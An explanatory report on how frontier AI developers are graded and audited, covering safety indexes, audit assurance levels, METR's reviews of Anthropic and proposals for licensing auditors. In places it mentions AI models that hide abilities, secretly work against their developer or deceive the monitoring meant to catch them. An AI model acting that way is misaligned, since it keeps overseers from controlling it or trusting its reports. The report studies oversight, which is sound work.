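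The clearest effects are on disclosure. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the 2024 Transparency Index, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2025, developers clarified or corrected their disclosures after seeing their provisional scores, and the average rose by almost 10 points before publication. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft, and found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies they studied now disclosed such measures, and they credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures.

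Selling to businesses may partly explain the best results. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. IBM, which raised its score from 64 to 95 in a year, advertises its models to companies as trustworthy.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that refused said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

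The average score fell back to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. But some companies also disclosed less. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says Google's late release of documents for Gemini 2.5 drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. The lawmakers were concerned with Google's public promises, so their scrutiny is evidence that they care about disclosure, but not that they use the scores.

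Safety grades have moved less. Seven companies appear in both the July 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Their average score rose from 1.40 to 1.47, a small change given that the Institute also altered some indicators. Google gained 0.25 and Meta 0.26, while xAI lost 0.58.

Companies seem willing to answer the Institute's questions. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the Institute's survey for the first time. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Answering improves a company's grade without obliging it to change anything.

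Leading developers weakened their promises despite being graded. The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.64 in July 2025 to 2.66 a year later.

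Journalists readily use the grades because a C+ makes an easy headline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the latest edition to argue that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, described the previous edition as a report card that companies would not want to display. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model works in practice.

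The influence on law is probably more important. Wan and colleagues report that the first Transparency Index contributed to the EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and to a bill in the US Congress. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the 13 people who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The researchers have since matched their questions about training data to the summary that EU law requires. If scores on those questions rise, it will be hard to know whether companies were responding to the index or obeying the law.

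Stelling and colleagues hope that investors will use their ratings to judge how exposed a company is to AI risks. Investors already use ESG ratings in a similar way, but ESG raters disagree with one another, and AI raters might too. A fund that avoided every company with a low grade could then hold quite different companies depending on whose grades it used.

### Paper promises and actual safety

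Critics of such ratings object that they reward what a company publishes, which may have little to do with how safe its products are. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks in July 2025, and xAI left them out of the final version, released in August.

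A framework can also score well but be useless. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that sets clear thresholds for dangerous capabilities but puts them too high to catch anything before release. SaferAI would give credit for the thresholds, because it checks whether a company has made a commitment and can't tell whether the commitment would work.

The Transparency Index gives companies templates with sample answers, and IBM's answers closely followed their format. The templates make disclosures easier to compare, but they also let a company raise its score by learning how the researchers grade answers. A company can get a point for saying that it lacks some information, as long as it names the supplier that has it. This seems fair to a developer that rents its computers and doesn't know how much electricity they use, but the public still doesn't learn the answer.

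Stelling and colleagues answer that developers should write down their commitments so that outsiders can hold them to account. A low score may be unfair to a company with good private practices, but the company can fix that by documenting them. They admit that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that documents more is also more careful.

California's SB 53 makes the written promises more binding by requiring large developers to publish a framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to keep them vague, because a company that writes "we may consider pausing" is harder to fine than one that writes "we will pause". SaferAI encourages firm commitments by scoring them higher, but a poor rating doesn't directly cost a company money.

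Wan and colleagues have a simpler defence, because they set out to measure transparency and don't present it as safety. They have also tried to give less credit for empty answers. A company could once get a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The Future of Life Institute makes the most use of evidence beyond companies' own documents. Its reviewers consider lawsuits, news investigations and results on public safety tests, and in 2026 it added indicators for serious incidents and military use. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Such evidence is harder for companies to polish, but it favours companies that few people use or investigate. The reviewers found no reports of retaliation against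 whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but disagreed about how to treat this. Some gave the companies credit, while others thought there was nothing to judge.

The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much developers spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Checking either would require access to the companies' own records.

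## Outside auditors of AI developers and who approves them

A few AI developers have begun to open their records to outside auditors, who can check claims that public graders have to take on trust. The developer usually chooses the auditor and can keep confidential evidence out of the published report. Auditors need the developer's consent to start work but don't need a licence. Under several proposals, governments would license auditors, assign them to companies or inspect their work.

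### What an auditor can see

In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. A grader with access only to the public report would have known only that Anthropic reported a speed-up below two.

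Inside access also lets an auditor compare a company's rules with its conduct. Suppose a safety framework says that a committee must approve every release. A grader working from public information can give credit for the rule, but an auditor can also read the committee's records, see whether it met before or after the release, and ask its members what they knew.

Outsiders mostly test the products a company sells, which can lead them to the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. The company may use a riskier model internally than the one it sells. It may change a product's settings after the test, such as by letting a chatbot run code. Parts that are safe on their own may be dangerous together. The public product may be well protected while the model's weights, the numbers that make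 it work, are easy to steal.

An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit can establish. The cost estimates in the table are very rough.

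| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Hidden abilities, or staff not following the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, or secret training runs | $1 million or more |
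| AAL-3 | Years | The inner workings of all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. Such an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

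An auditor who checks a random sample is more likely to catch widespread carelessness than a few bad cases. Suppose a company ran 1,000 safety tests and misreported five of them. An auditor who repeats 100 tests at random has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Repeating 500 raises the chance to 97% but costs much more. Neither sample would reveal a test that the company left off the list.

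At the higher levels, auditors therefore try to account for all of a company's computing power. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, it has 72 million chip-hours to explain. If its logs cover only 69 million, the missing 3 million are equivalent to running 10,000 chips for 12.5 days. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have trained a model it didn't mention.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time but suggested it might eventually be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

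The paper's many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, the insurer AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful because, unlike a plain "audited" label, they show what an auditor hasn't checked.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment in its models posed little risk of catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the other claims were wrong.

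METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review falls short of AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because AAL-1 includes testing the system. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions.

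METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But METR reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model, even if Anthropic takes the same precautions.

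Some examples in the internal report, which Anthropic left out of the public version, led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learn that METR lowered its opinion, but they can't judge whether the examples justified this or how serious the weakness was.

METR then got much deeper access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The team's six members work with company hardware and office space and can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can still redact confidential information.

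According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list in general terms what was missing.

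In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this, and they have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence for it.

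Reviews can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) criticised an earlier risk report, then said in an updated review in May 2026 that it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

### Access on the developer's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers a single large training run.

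Apollo's six-person team will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms protect OpenAI against rumours, but they also let it delay publication of embarrassing information that only its staff know.

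In September, before METR's deeper access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges's reasons are that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those people.

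The last objection is the most serious. METR's critical findings suggest that friendships haven't stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic. But unlike a bank under government supervision, an AI company in a voluntary arrangement can dismiss its auditor just when the auditor becomes most inconvenient.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR, thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She would have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators. This would make it easier to spot an auditor that was too friendly to developers. But the best evidence is hard to publish when it is also commercially valuable, as Anthropic's redactions show.

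### The experiment in Gujarat

Even an auditor with full access may hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. Brundage and colleagues say that fees must not depend on the findings, but warn that an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. They want the field to make progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and would not let developers pay their own auditors at AAL-3.

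The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories there with the state's pollution regulator.

About half the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, with a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Separate teams returned to some factories to repeat the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

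Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the teams that repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

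The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Better reports presumably worked because the regulator could punish factories, even order them to close, and now knew better which ones deserved it.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the common fund, the repeat checks or the bonus. A government that copied only one of them might get a much smaller effect.

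AI audits also differ from pollution audits in ways that weaken the comparison. A second team can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent auditors may disagree about the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few groups can examine a frontier developer. If no regulator acts on the report, a developer also has less reason to change.

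Parts of the design could still work. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to the computing power they use, and an independent board could pick the auditor from a list of qualified ones. A second team could repeat a random tenth of the tests with clear answers, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack. This would catch an auditor who invented results, but not one who chose the wrong tests.

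### Private verifiers with a state licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments create a market for regulation. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

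The proposal is attractive because private firms can pay for scarce technical staff and revise their methods faster than a legislature can revise a law. Clark's company would be among those choosing a regulator, which is a reason to look closely at how the proposal would prevent companies from choosing a lenient one.

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. The nonprofit Fathom, which supported the bill, has continued to promote the idea under the name "independent verification organizations".

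Legislators also removed the audit requirement from SB 53, which California did pass that year. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The final law requires them to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

The main objection to SB 813's approach is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. Suppose a certificate saves a developer $20 million in expected legal costs. A strict verifier requires $15 million of extra safety work, and a lenient one requires $2 million. If courts treat both certificates alike, the developer gains $5 million with the strict verifier and $18 million with the lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to please the companies that chose them.

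Europe already uses private certifiers, supervised by governments, to approve medical devices. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one that had been withdrawn for safety reasons, and found a certifier willing to approve it. When the EU later tightened its rules, some certifiers left the market, and manufacturers complained of long waits for the others. Stricter approval therefore risks a shortage of certifiers, especially in a field that starts with few qualified firms.

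Hadfield and Clark's main remedy is for the government to judge private regulators by results, which works well for frequent accidents but badly for rare ones. Suppose a private regulator has five clients, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident per year if the regulator is careful and a 3% chance if it is lenient. Over ten years, a careful regulator has a 61% chance of a clean record and a lenient one has a 22% chance, so the government could easily renew a lenient regulator's licence by mistake.

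Inspecting the verifiers' work would give an earlier warning of problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and could standardise the terms of audit contracts to stop developers from shopping around.

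Lawmakers could reduce or remove the legal protection, so that developers would gain less from a weak certificate. They could also make verifiers pay part of the damages when a certified developer causes harm. That would discourage leniency, but a small verifier could never pay for a catastrophe, and the liability might drive careful firms out of the business. Assigning verifiers to developers, as in Gujarat, addresses the incentive to be lenient most directly. But developers could then no longer reward a verifier for being faster or more competent, which was one of the reasons for having a market.

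### Approving people, processes or firms

A government can approve auditors by certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared these three options in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

The department preferred to start with individual auditors rather than methods or firms, because AI auditing had too few settled standards. Certifying a method requires agreement on what a good method is, and accrediting a firm requires a standard to assess it against. The department planned to bring organisations together to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. It also wanted to work out what information developers should share with auditors.

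Starting with a register of professionals is sensible, because people in the field can agree that auditors need to understand statistics and avoid conflicts of interest before they agree on how to test for deception. But qualified people can still do bad audits, as Enron's licensed accountants did, so checks on firms would need to follow.

For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. It found that evaluators often lacked access to the models and training data they needed, that they depended on developers' goodwill, and that companies could train models to do well on known tests. The Institute concluded that evaluations are useful but can't establish by themselves that a model is safe.

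A professional certificate does not give an auditor access to a developer's information. A well-qualified auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to show can reach a wrong conclusion even with good methods. Governments could address this by giving approved auditors a legal right to information, as company law entitles financial auditors to see a client's books.

### Whether a handful of auditors will dominate

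A few firms can dominate auditing even when many are licensed, as has happened with company accounts. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office found that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audited 98% of American public companies with revenues above $1 billion. More than a thousand firms have registered with the US oversight board, but a multinational needs an auditor with staff in many countries and experience of its industry, and investors recognise the four names.

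Losing one large auditor makes regulators more dependent on those that remain. Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number of big audit firms from five to four. In 2005 US prosecutors had evidence that KPMG, one of the four, had sold illegal tax shelters, but they settled for a fine and supervision instead of a trial that might have destroyed the firm. A regulator that relied on two or three AI auditors would find it just as hard to take away a licence.

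Frontier AI auditing already depends on only a few groups. One of them, METR, has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI and, in its spring pilot, with Google and Meta. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or own shares in them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless they can't find suitable ones.

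Staffing seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would cost $9 million, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But if every company needed a team of six, as Anthropic and OpenAI's projects have, the nine audits would occupy 54 specialists. Each audit would also need the developer's permission to start.

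The small number of clients also favours having few auditors. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor that worked for all nine companies at equal fees, with no other income, would get 11% from each. If two firms divided the nine, each client would provide at least 20% of its auditor's fees. More competition would therefore make auditors more dependent on each client, unless they had other work or the money came from a common fund.

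Specialists may still find work alongside a few lead auditors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, while Goodfire examines the inner workings of OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor take responsibility for the audit's conclusion and hire such specialists for particular parts. A developer would then deal with one main auditor, but that auditor could replace a weak specialist without restarting the audit.

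Specialists have conflicts of interest too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to admit outside evaluators permanently, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, each company still decides whom to admit and on what terms. Legislation could make access mandatory, protect auditors from dismissal and establish who approves them.

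The federal proposals of autumn 2026 would also determine whether states can approve auditors themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, that would override significant parts of state AI law. Critics also objected that the draft made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. If Congress passed such a bill, states might no longer be able to license verifiers as SB 813 proposed, and there might be no authority able to act quickly when an auditor reported a serious danger.
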